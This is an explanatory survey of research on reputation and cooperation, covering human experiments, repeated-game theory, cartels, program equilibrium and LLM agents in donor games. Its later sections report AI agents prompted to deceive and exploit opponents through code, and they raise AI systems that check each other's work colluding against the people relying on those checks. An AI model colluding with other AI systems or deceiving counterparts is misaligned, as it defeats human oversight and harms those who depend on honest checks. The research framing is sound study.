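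People also forgave more as the benefit rose, but they were about as lenient at a ratio of 4 as at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 2, an estimated 46% used a lenient but unforgiving version of grim trigger, which refuses for good after two or three consecutive rounds containing a refusal. At a ratio of 4, only 16% did so, and the most common cooperative strategy was tit for two tats, at 20%.

Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated what each strategy would earn against the mixture of strategies they had estimated. At the highest benefit, tit for two tats earned 29.7 points per game, tit for tat 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and ALLD 21.0. In every treatment where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the highest-earning strategy in use was lenient, but not always forgiving. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, it was the grim trigger that waits for two rounds of defection.

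Win-stay, lose-shift did much worse than its success in evolutionary simulations would suggest. It was an equilibrium at the highest benefit, yet Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of it in any treatment with an error rate of one in eight. They suspect that people find it strange to help a partner right after both have refused. People also remembered more than players in the simplest models do. With errors, only 33% of players used rules that look back at most one round, compared with 76% in error-free games (including data from earlier experiments).

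These findings have some independent support. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful.

A companion experiment led by Rand and Fudenberg kept the errors but let players see what their partners had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. Most players responded only to intentions, and they used simpler strategies with shorter memories than players who could not see intentions. But when the returns to cooperation were high, some players overlooked an attempted refusal if an error had turned it into help.

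### What people want to know about strangers

Experiments on indirect reciprocity prevent partners from repaying each other, so that only reputation can make helping worthwhile. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) let donors see how often a recipient had given and refused. Donors gave more often to people who had been generous, according to the summary in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005). But this result fits standing and stern judging as well as image scoring, because all three norms approve of helping people with good reputations.

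To distinguish between the norms, experimenters have to show donors second-order information, meaning how a recipient's own past recipients had behaved. Milinski and colleagues did this in 2001 when they tested image scoring against standing. *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) reports that this information did not affect whom people helped, and suggests that people may struggle to combine so much information at once.

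In an experiment by Bolton and colleagues, 192 students at Penn State University played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Donors saw either nothing about the recipient, the recipient's last act, or that act together with the last act of the person it had affected.

When helping cost $0.75, donors who saw no information helped 19% of the time, and each additional piece of information raised that rate. When helping cost $0.25, donors who saw no information already helped 75% of the time. Showing donors the recipient's last act slightly lowered the rate, though sessions varied too much to be sure of the drop, and only second-order information raised it.

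Donors who had second-order information paid some attention to whom a recipient had helped. They helped 91% of people who had helped a helper and 80% of people who had helped a refuser at the low cost, and 66% and 49% at the high cost, but both differences were only marginally significant. Donors also helped people whose refusals were justified somewhat more often than people whose refusals were not (75% against 50% at the low cost, 32% against 29% at the high cost), but neither difference was statistically significant. These results lean slightly towards stern judging, although at both costs people who had helped a refuser received more help than people who had justifiably refused one.

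Swakman and colleagues found the opposite emphasis when they let donors decide what to look up. Their 160 participants, in groups of ten, played 100 rounds in which helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three acts. In six groups, they could click on one of these acts for free to see the record of the person it had affected. In six others, a click cost 5 points, and in the remaining four, this record was unavailable.

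In about a third of the decisions where they could, donors asked how the recipient's past partners had behaved toward others. They asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, so they seem to have used the answer to decide close cases. Most requests were about refusals rather than help, 62.5% when information was free and 87.5% when it cost points. When donors looked up a refusal, they helped the recipient much more often if the person refused had been selfish.

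People thus do tend to excuse a justified refusal, which is the main element of simple standing. In the statistical analysis, though, the recipient's own record still counted about twice as much as the record of the person they had refused. Groups with free second-order information helped 60% of the time, against 48% without it, but with so few groups the difference was not significant.

Individuals also differed widely, whereas most models assume that everyone in a population judges by one norm. Swakman and colleagues could classify 131 of the participants. The largest group looked only at whether the recipient had helped. They helped people who had refused three times 4% of the time, and people who had helped three times 81% of the time. A substantial minority also used second-order information. All but one of them responded to whom a recipient had refused, and only one responded to whom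 a recipient had helped, which stern judges need to know.

A few participants seemed to help only to protect their own records, as image scoring encourages donors to do. These donors helped 60% of the time when their own recent record was poor but only 15% of the time after helping twice. People who always helped or always refused were also uncommon.

People often leave information unused, even when it is free. Too much of it may even do harm, as dos Santos, Braithwaite and Wedekind (2014) reported in *Exposure to superfluous information reduces cooperation and increases antisocial punishment in reputation-based interactions*. Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013), in *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, found that personal experience and reputation influence each other. Pal and colleagues summarise the experimental evidence as showing that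 people often combine the two, so they do not simply pick the better source.

### Being seen by the neighbours

*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014) describes a test of observability outside the laboratory, run with a Californian electricity company. The company wanted customers to let it curb their air conditioning remotely when demand threatened to cause blackouts. Volunteers accepted a small inconvenience that benefited everyone on the grid. The company wrote to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Residents signed up with their name and unit number on some sheets, and on others with only a code that hid their identity.

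In the main comparison of 1,408 residents, the sign-up rate was 8.8% when neighbours could see residents' names and 3.0% when they could not. The company's earlier policy of offering $25 raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. If the effect of money were proportional to the amount, the company would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of visible names.

Visibility mattered most where neighbours were likely to meet again or notice the sheet.

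| Residents | Signed up anonymously | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The increases among renters and among residents of houses were not statistically significant. The pattern fits a concern for reputation, but owners and renters differ in many other ways, and the researchers could control for only some of them.

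They also sent letters without any mention of the common good to another 1,005 residents, expecting visibility to matter less if nobody saw signing up as a good deed. The effect did shrink, with 8.6% signing up publicly and 6.1% anonymously, although the evidence that it differed from the main result was weak. The public rate was almost the same as before, and the gap narrowed because more people signed up anonymously, which a concern for reputation does not obviously explain. The study shows that people do more when others can see them, but it did not measure the other side of indirect reciprocity, which is whether neighbours treated volunteers any better.

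### Did helping pay?

Reputation makes helping worthwhile only if helping raises the donor's chance of being helped later by more than c/b. The helping rates that Bolton and colleagues report allow a rough check of this condition, because each act determined what the next donor saw.

| What the next donor saw | Cost of helping | Chance of help after refusing | Chance of help after helping | Expected return from helping |
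|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last act | $0.25 | 58% | 69% | $0.13 |
| Last act | $0.75 | 30% | 43% | $0.16 |
| Last act and its context | $0.25 | 57% | 90% | $0.41 |
| Last act and its context | $0.75 | 31% | 60% | $0.36 |

Helping earned back its cost only when that cost was low and donors had second-order information. In other conditions, the return was low because donors discriminated much less sharply than the discriminators in the models, with whom helping would have raised the chance of being helped from zero to one. Helping was not quite profitable even among the largest group in Swakman and colleagues' experiment, who responded strongly to the recipient's record. Among such people, someone who always helped would be helped 77 percentage points more often than someone who always refused. That is worth about 192 points each time they are a recipient, slightly less than the 200 they give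 up each time they are a donor.

Participants nevertheless helped in more than half of the encounters, so immediate payoffs alone cannot explain their behaviour. Some may have been passing on help they had received. Across Bolton and colleagues' treatments, donors helped 71% of the time if they had received help in their last turn as recipient, and 33% of the time if they had not. Donors showed this pattern even when they knew nothing about the recipient.

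These sessions were too short to show whether such cooperation would last. Bolton and colleagues' participants knew when the game would end, and helping was lowest in the final round in 10 of 12 sessions. In games with no fixed end, learning was slow. At the highest benefit in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, 23% of players still used ALLD near the end of the session, although it earned 29% less than tit for two tats. About 16% had refused to cooperate in more than 85% of rounds, so they had little chance to discover that cooperating earned more. In an evolutionary model with strong selection, a strategy this far behind would soon disappear.

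Experiments can also make a vulnerable strategy look secure. Tit for two tats did well partly because nobody exploited its leniency, although players could have earned 0.2% more by refusing to cooperate in the first round and then following the same rule. That gain is too small to notice in a 90-minute session, but it could matter over many generations in a large population. In Nowak's simulations, cooperation ends after a slow drift towards excessive leniency, which takes far more rounds of copying than the ten or so games each person played.

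Finally, participants bring norms with them, so an experiment shows which norms they already hold but not which would win if all had to compete. The field study cites a US laboratory experiment in which people contributed much more to a common fund when their contributions were visible in later one-to-one games. Visibility had no such effect among students in Romania who played the same games, because they did not penalise people who had contributed little.

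## Perfect monitoring: seeing every action, and seeing the rule behind it

Participants in the experiments saw at most a few of a stranger's past acts. Under perfect monitoring, agents instead see every past act without error, or can even read the rule another agent follows before it has acted. Economists and computer scientists have studied both cases, mostly by asking which patterns of behaviour can be equilibria. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than evolutionary stability because it allows another behaviour to do equally well.

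### The folk theorem

The main result about visible acts is the folk theorem for repeated games. If the same players see every act and further rounds are likely enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than that player could guarantee alone. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a player who always refuses earns at least zero, so any pattern that leaves both players above zero qualifies.

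The table gives four such patterns for Ann and Ben, who each choose in every round whether to help. They enforce each pattern with the threat that both will refuse for good after any departure, as under grim trigger. The last column shows how likely another round must be for the pattern to be an equilibrium.

| Pattern | Ann's average | Ben's average | Chance of another round (w) needed |
|---|---|---|---|
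| Both always help | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Ben always helps, Ann helps in every second round | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Both help in one round out of ten | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Both always refuse | 0 | 0 | any |

The second pattern is unfair to Ben, but he would get nothing if he refused to go along with it. The third gives the two players only a tenth of what they could earn, and neither can improve it alone, since a player who helps in an idle round loses 1 and gets nothing back. Of these four patterns, only mutual refusal is an equilibrium at w = 0.1, but all four are at w = 0.9.

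Reputation can sustain an equally wide range of norms. Boyd and Richerson made this point about punishment in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, and refusing to help can serve as punishment. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, opinions are public, and observers approve of donors only if they also perform a ritual that costs 3 and benefits nobody. A good label is worth 5, as it was for the familiar norms, while helping and performing the ritual together cost 4. Agents keep up the ritual because dropping it would save 3 and lose 5, even though each of them earns 1 per round instead of the 4 they would earn without it. More accurate monitoring would only make the ritual easier to enforce.

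Perfect monitoring thus widens the range of behaviour that can be stable, but which behaviour a population reaches still depends on where it starts and how agents copy one another.

### Enforcement by a community

The basic folk theorem requires partners who meet repeatedly. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended it to agents who change partners, so that others have to sanction a refusal to cooperate. He found that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label that is updated systematically, as reputations are in models of indirect reciprocity. He also gave an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each agent knows only its own experience.

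Such a community relies on contagion. Everybody helps until somebody refuses them, and from then on they refuse everybody. Take four players who meet in random pairs, with a chance w that the game continues after each round. Ann refuses Ben. In the next round she has one chance in three of meeting Ben again, who refuses her. Otherwise Ann and Ben each meet one of the two remaining players, Ann collects another 5, and from then on all four refuse one another. Helping throughout is worth 4/(1 − w) to Ann, while refusing is worth

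5 + 10w/(3 − w).

At w = 0.5 these come to 8 and 7, so she does better by helping. The threat works when w is above about 0.38.

The threat must also be worth carrying out. After Ann refuses him, Ben could keep helping the others for a while, which would slow the collapse and keep some help coming his way. In this example he prefers to keep helping once w exceeds 0.9, so the threat is no longer credible. Very patient players can therefore be harder to discipline this way than moderately patient ones.

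Ellison (1994) dealt with this difficulty in three steps (set out in lecture notes from Northwestern University, 2023). He first let all players see the same random number in each round, so that they can coordinate when to stop punishing and resume helping. Cooperation then becomes possible however large the gain from refusing a helper and the loss from helping a refuser. He next showed that sufficiently patient players don't need the random number. Finally, he showed that his equilibria survive occasional mistakes, whereas under plain contagion a single accidental refusal eventually ends all cooperation.

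If all four players could see every act, they could refuse Ann alone. The threat would then work whenever w is at least 0.2, in a group of any size. The other three would keep helping one another and average about 2.7 per round, because each meets Ann a third of the time and earns nothing in those rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, similarly contrast small groups, which can observe individuals accurately and so exclude or punish them, with large groups that have limited information, which can fall back on contagion. Better monitoring lets a community punish just as severely with much less harm to the innocent.

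### When more information makes cooperation harder

In a separate 1992 result, Kandori showed that more accurate public signals can only enlarge the set of payoffs that players can sustain, as long as they condition their behaviour on public information alone. If a signal is too informative, they can agree to ignore part of it. They cannot do this with private information, because nobody can make a player disregard what it privately knows.

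*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) studies information sharing in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so they saw only the total. Several other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. These practices conflict with economists' long-held assumption that cartels benefit when members can see one another's prices and sales.

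According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, information helps a cartel detect cheating and adapt its prices to market conditions, but it also helps a firm choose when and where to cheat. They illustrate the last effect with two sellers who each bring either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. A seller who alone has the right product for the weather earns 100, and each earns 30 if both have it. If sun and rain are equally likely and there is no forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects to earn 50. A seller who switched to the other's product would expect only 15. With an accurate forecast, both bring the product in demand and earn 30.

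In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of everyone else's. Firms know one another's costs, notice any intrusion into their own market, and can set the best price at home without knowing conditions elsewhere. Information about other markets therefore doesn't help them run the cartel, but it does help a firm that wants to break the agreement and sell in another's market. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that more precise information never makes this arrangement easier to sustain, and under some further conditions makes it harder.

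The effect can be moderate. In one of their examples, ten firms face demand of 3 or 4 in each market, and serving another firm's market adds a cost of 1 per unit. Demand in each market stays the same from one period to the next 90% of the time. By their formulas, the largest one-off gain from cheating is about 10.4 when firms see only total industry sales and about 12.7 when they see every firm's prices and sales. A cheating firm that sees only total sales does best to undercut everyone at a price low enough to win even the weak markets, so it charges less than it needs to in the strong ones. Seeing the details raises the weight that firms must place on next period's profits, which plays the part of w, from about 0.79 to about 0.82.

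A signal that improves detection can also make collusion harder. In another example, firms do not always notice intrusions, and the same signal that makes intrusions more visible also gives firms more information about demand abroad. Collusion is easiest with partial information, and equally difficult with none and with perfect information. With no information, an intrusion that fails to win the market goes unnoticed, while perfect information lets a firm know exactly when an intrusion will succeed.

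Making actions visible can do harm even when demand and costs never change. Suppose one firm can set a low price that keeps a rival out or a high price that earns more but invites the rival in. The firm is so impatient that it will accept the low price only if it can charge the high one in the next period. A rival that sees these prices knows when the high price is coming and enters. If the prices are hidden, an intermediary can tell the firm to alternate without revealing to the rival whether the high price falls in odd or even periods. The rival then never thinks the high price is more than 50% likely, which is too low for it to enter. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this only for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. They say that a more complicated construction could widen this range. When one market is a hundred times larger, one of the firms can be much more patient.

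In these examples, information does harm because it lets a firm recognise the best moments to cheat. This harm does not arise in a donation game where the stakes never change and everybody always helps, because no round is more tempting than another. It could arise where stakes vary, or where a tolerant norm gives each agent a period in which others can predict that refusals will go unpunished.

Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of collusion can defend themselves by pointing out how little information they shared. In later work on pricing algorithms, *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an intermediary that observes demand or costs and tells competing firms only part of what it knows. To maximise the firms' joint profit, it tells them the exact state when that state is below some cutoff, and otherwise only that it is above the cutoff.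 Collusion may therefore be most effective when one observer sees a great deal and the members see less.

### Reading the other player's program

So far agents have inferred what others will do from their past actions. Strangers without reputations who meet only once have no past actions to go on, and refusing is the better choice whatever the other player does. Tennenholtz (2004) showed that refusing is no longer always better if players can read one another's rules. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an act, and each program receives the other's source code before deciding whether to help. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

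The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which helps only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Suppose Ann submits CliqueBot. If Ben does the same, both help and he earns 4. If he submits anything else, Ann's program refuses, and the most he can earn is zero. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single meeting, without memory or future rounds. In a repeated game, Ann can respond to Ben's refusal only in a later round, but here her program responds to his choice of program in the same round.

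CliqueBot is also so strict that it refuses to help a program that always helps, or even a copy of itself with one variable renamed. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) described a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It helps only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will help it. No program can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that the other will help.

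It is less obvious what happens when two copies of DupocBot meet, since each seems to need a proof about the other before it can help. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they were provable, resolves this. Take the statement "DupocBot helps DupocBot". If it has a short enough proof, both copies find the proof and help, so the statement is true. The proof system can itself verify this reasoning, and Löb's theorem then implies that the statement does have a proof. When the length limit is large enough, each copy finds the proof and helps. DupocBot still refuses any program that refuses it.

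The same logic can make refusal self-fulfilling. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the more trusting counterpart, helps unless it can prove that the other will refuse. Yet two copies of CupodBot refuse each other, because a proof that they refuse would make them refuse, and so such a proof exists.

Like visible actions, visible rules widen the set of equilibria without removing the bad ones. If both players submit a program that always refuses to cooperate, neither gains by switching to another, even if each can read the other's code.

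### Which programs survive

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, asked which of these equilibria a population would reach. They worked out what each of eight programs does against every other in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Each simulated population started from a random mixture of the eight and followed replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the population average. All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation, although universal refusal was also an equilibrium.

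| Program | Whom it helps | Runs it survived |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Those it can prove will help it | 1,000 |
| TitForTatBot | Those who would help an unconditional helper | 985 |
| CooperateBot | Everybody | 962 |
| CupodBot | Everybody except those it can prove will refuse it | 0 |
| EBot | Those who would refuse an unconditional refuser but help an unconditional helper, or failing that a program that mirrors its opponent | 0 |
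| DBot | Those who would refuse an unconditional refuser | 0 |
| OBot | Those who would help both an unconditional helper and an unconditional refuser | 0 |
| DefectBot | Nobody | 0 |

In 955 runs the three surviving programs, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, coexisted. They all help one another, so each earns 2 per meeting and selection favors none of them. But the population still needs DupocBot to keep exploiters out. A defector earns 3 from every CooperateBot it meets and nothing from the other two, so it averages less than 2 only while CooperateBot makes up less than two thirds of the population. OBot can exploit TitForTatBot, which limits TitForTatBot's share in a similar way. Given both limits, DupocBot must make up at least one ninth of a fully cooperative population, and its share in the simulations never fell below 15%.

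None of the surviving programs refuses others for helping defectors. DupocBot is strict about evidence and refuses whenever its search fails, but it checks only how the other program will treat it, so it helps CooperateBot, which also helps defectors. TitForTatBot also ignores how others treat defectors, and CooperateBot helps everyone. Forgiveness in its usual sense does not apply here, because a single meeting offers no earlier refusal to overlook. EBot comes closest to a stern judge, since it refuses anyone who would help an unconditional refuser, but it disappeared in every run. TitForTatBot refuses EBot because EBot exploits CooperateBot, and DupocBot cannot prove in time that EBot will help.

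That last outcome depends on how long a proof must be to show that another search has failed, which is an open question in logic. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs do not fit within DupocBot's limit, then repeated the analysis on the opposite assumption, under which DupocBot and EBot help each other. The fully cooperative equilibria were the same, but 41 of the 1,000 populations remained stuck in universal refusal. Populations also got stuck in 2.5% of runs when the researchers added two "troll" programs, one of which helps everybody, including defectors, except DupocBot.

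The results also depend on which programs compete. The simulations included only eight hand-picked programs, far fewer than the 4,096 strategies in the search for the leading eight, and left out CliqueBot. They provide evidence that a strict minority can protect a lenient majority when rules are visible, but much weaker evidence about which of all possible programs would win.

### Seeing only part of the rule

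Agents rarely have complete access to one another's rules. They may be able to test another agent's responses, or know only that it comes from the same developer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty that this information removes, from 0 (all eight equally likely) to 1 (the program is known exactly).

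This kind of information does not help if players can change their programs without anyone noticing. Suppose Ben can examine Ann's program only by running it on a list of test cases. Ann can submit a program that helps in every test but refuses in the real meeting, and Ben's program will respond to it as it would to one that always helps. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such hidden changes, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of the original game, so both players refuse.

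In the simulations, programs with imperfect information could mistake similar programs for each other. One version measured similarity by how programs act against the other seven and themselves, and another by comparing their code. Each program helped if the probability that it faced a program it would help under perfect information reached a threshold called caution. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

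| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, almost every population ended with everyone refusing to help, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled and both players helped in about a fifth of meetings. Under the alternative assumption about proof lengths, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

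Programs that cooperate only when certain therefore need perfect information, while programs that accept some risk can cooperate after learning fairly little. Better monitoring makes strictness viable in this limited sense. This result does not show that selection would favour strictness, because all programs in a run were equally cautious. More tolerant programs also cooperated fully at every higher level of transparency, so cautious populations did not cooperate more than tolerant ones.

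Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these results because cooperation is not always desirable. If AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, helping one another may amount to collusion against the people who rely on the checks.

### Language models that write the programs

Proof-searching programs are difficult to build for realistic agents, but language models can write and read ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategies written as programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would help in all ten rounds against a partner who always helps. They also removed comments and replaced meaningful names with random strings so that models could not recognise a strategy from its label.

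The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% on the fully disguised version. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. These models are now old, but even an accurate model can misjudge a program, whereas DupocBot acts only on a proof. A program that merely looks cooperative can exploit an agent that misreads one program in eight.

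Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents submitted programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code during play. Between stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

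The agents' instructions shaped the programs they wrote. According to GPT-4o, another language model used to judge the programs, agents with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tricks and sometimes copied their opponents' logic. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses and were the main users of feints. They did exploit the cooperative agents, but only to a modest degree.

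The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. They also became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as agents settled on variants of tit for tat that respond to the opponent's moves. Once the agents could learn from repeated play, reading the rule added little, and they returned to direct reciprocity.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs to see which type would prevail. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture even with complete access to code. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both other types.

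The payoffs came from ten runs per pairing of a single model, and the agents may have learned tit for tat from their training data. Earlier, Hutter (2020) trained reinforcement-learning agents, which improve by trial and error, with full access to one another's strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that these agents did not converge on cooperation.

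## How language-model agents judge and reciprocate

Unlike the program-writing agents, few language-model agents can read one another's code. An agent usually knows nothing about a stranger except what a designer puts in its prompt. Experimenters can therefore control exactly what agents observe and remember, though most of the experiments below vary the model or the rules instead.

### A donor game over generations

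Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and paired them at random for 12 rounds, never matching the same two agents twice. Agents alternated between donor and recipient. Donors chose how much to give up, and recipients received double. If everyone always gave everything, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The experiment ran for ten generations.

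A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the person who received that gift had given the round before, and the same information one step further back. The donor learned about three people but saw only one act by the recipient.

Every agent in a run used the same model, and each model had five runs. Average wealth rose across generations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But two of the five Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. First-generation agents in those runs gave 44% and 47% of their units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold for initial giving. That would fit the basins of attraction in the theory, but five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

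Vallinder and Hughes tested memory by cutting the chain from three steps to one, so that donors saw only the recipient's last gift. Cooperation then grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This suggests that the agents used second-order information, but not necessarily to excuse justified refusals. One tenth-generation Claude agent gave 19% plus a weighted average of the three gifts in the chain, with weights of 76%, 19% and 5%. If the recipient last gave 30% and the third person in the chain gave 50%, the agent would give about 46% when the recipient's gift went to someone who had given 10%, and about 60% when it went to someone who had given 80%. Simple standing would favour the first recipient, whose low gift was better justified. Vallinder and Hughes offer another explanation, that the longer chain shows agents how generous the population is.

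It is also unclear whether selection produced the rise in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so, so the trend may partly reflect how each model rewrites the strategies it reads.

In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14.29% and ended up much poorer. The Claude result fits the theory that punishment is most valuable when agents seldom carry it out, but the Claude runs varied so much that the option may not have caused the gain.

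### Newer models and gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed end, even if everybody sees every act. This objection applies less to Vallinder and Hughes's experiment because they did not tell their agents when the game would end. Zhu and colleagues compared donation games of known length with games that agents believed would continue indefinitely. They prove that public knowledge of every act can sustain cooperation in the indefinite games if agents give the next round a weight of at least c/b, the usual threshold. Public gossip can do the same if recipients report truthfully.

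The experiments covered eight models. In one condition, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also sent everyone a message about it, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
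| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The figures are averages of five runs, and the three lowest rates with gossip varied widely between runs. The runs were also short. Zhu and colleagues report image scores from −4 to 4, which implies that each agent acted as donor only four times.

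The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models responded to incentives much as the theory assumes. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and helped more when the prompt gave future rounds more weight. Some chat models helped in games where helping could not benefit them. When the researchers added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped, the others helped it less as criticism of it accumulated.

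Gossip told agents what had happened and how somebody judged it. Zhu and colleagues separated the two by replacing messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when they had an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with ordinary gossip. Theoretical models of indirect reciprocity assume such a shared meaning. Zhu and colleagues tested the step from private knowledge to gossip in experiments, but they treated perfect public monitoring only in their proofs.

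### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a norm

Agents may help more because they share a norm, because they imitate one another or because helping benefits them. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that researchers cannot distinguish these causes by behaviour alone. They had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. After each round, they privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable.

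Over 20 rounds the agents' answers converged, more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. When an agent's contribution differed from its own answers, the agent tended to move its next contribution towards them. But with GPT-4o Mini, one of the four small models tested, the answers about what was acceptable did not predict any adjustment.

Asking the questions also changed the agents' behaviour, because each agent's answers went into its later prompts. Contributions rose by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. The questions raised contributions more than either group discussion or letting agents choose partners by reputation. Agents who contributed less than their group received worse evaluations and became less likely to start a group, but they raised their next contribution only slightly. Discussion led them to raise it much more.

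Muralidharan and colleagues also introduced disruptive agents and found that expectations recovered faster than contributions. By their standard, the growing generosity of Claude agents is evidence of coordination but not yet of a norm.

### The labels models give

A more direct approach is to ask a model for the labels that define a norm. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 43,200 short stories to 21 models. In each story, a donor helped or refused a recipient whose reputation the prompt described as good or bad. The model had to call the donor good or bad. The stories varied the names, the wording and what the recipient needed.

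All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and condemned refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient but differed over refusing one, which placed them between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing and so took more account of the recipient's reputation.

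Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who could always help, always refuse or discriminate, and who took their opinions of one another from a language model. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and each kind of error occurred 1% of the time. With public reputations, agents helped 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. The rate under simple standing was well below the 98% that a population of discriminators could reach, because these agents could change strategy and unconditional helpers can drift in under that norm.

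The ranking of the norms changed when reputations were private. Cooperation under the Llama 3.3 70B norm collapsed almost to zero, while norms close to image scoring, such as that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, still produced moderate cooperation. Giving everyone the same model does not prevent this collapse, because the model's assessment depends on the user's existing opinion of the recipient.

The simulations assume that people adopt the model's verdict every time. They also represent each model with only four probabilities, although some models' verdicts shifted considerably with the context. Names suggesting a gender or region affected nearly all models' verdicts.

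Pires and colleagues tried to change the norm in a subset of models by adding instructions. They told the models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, but gave no strategic advice. All of these models moved towards image scoring, which rewards helping regardless of the recipient's reputation. In the simulations with public reputations, image scoring produces only about half as much cooperation as stern judging. It would be a reasonable choice if reputations were private, but the instructions did not say whether they were.

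### The group norm: all good, help; one bad, halt

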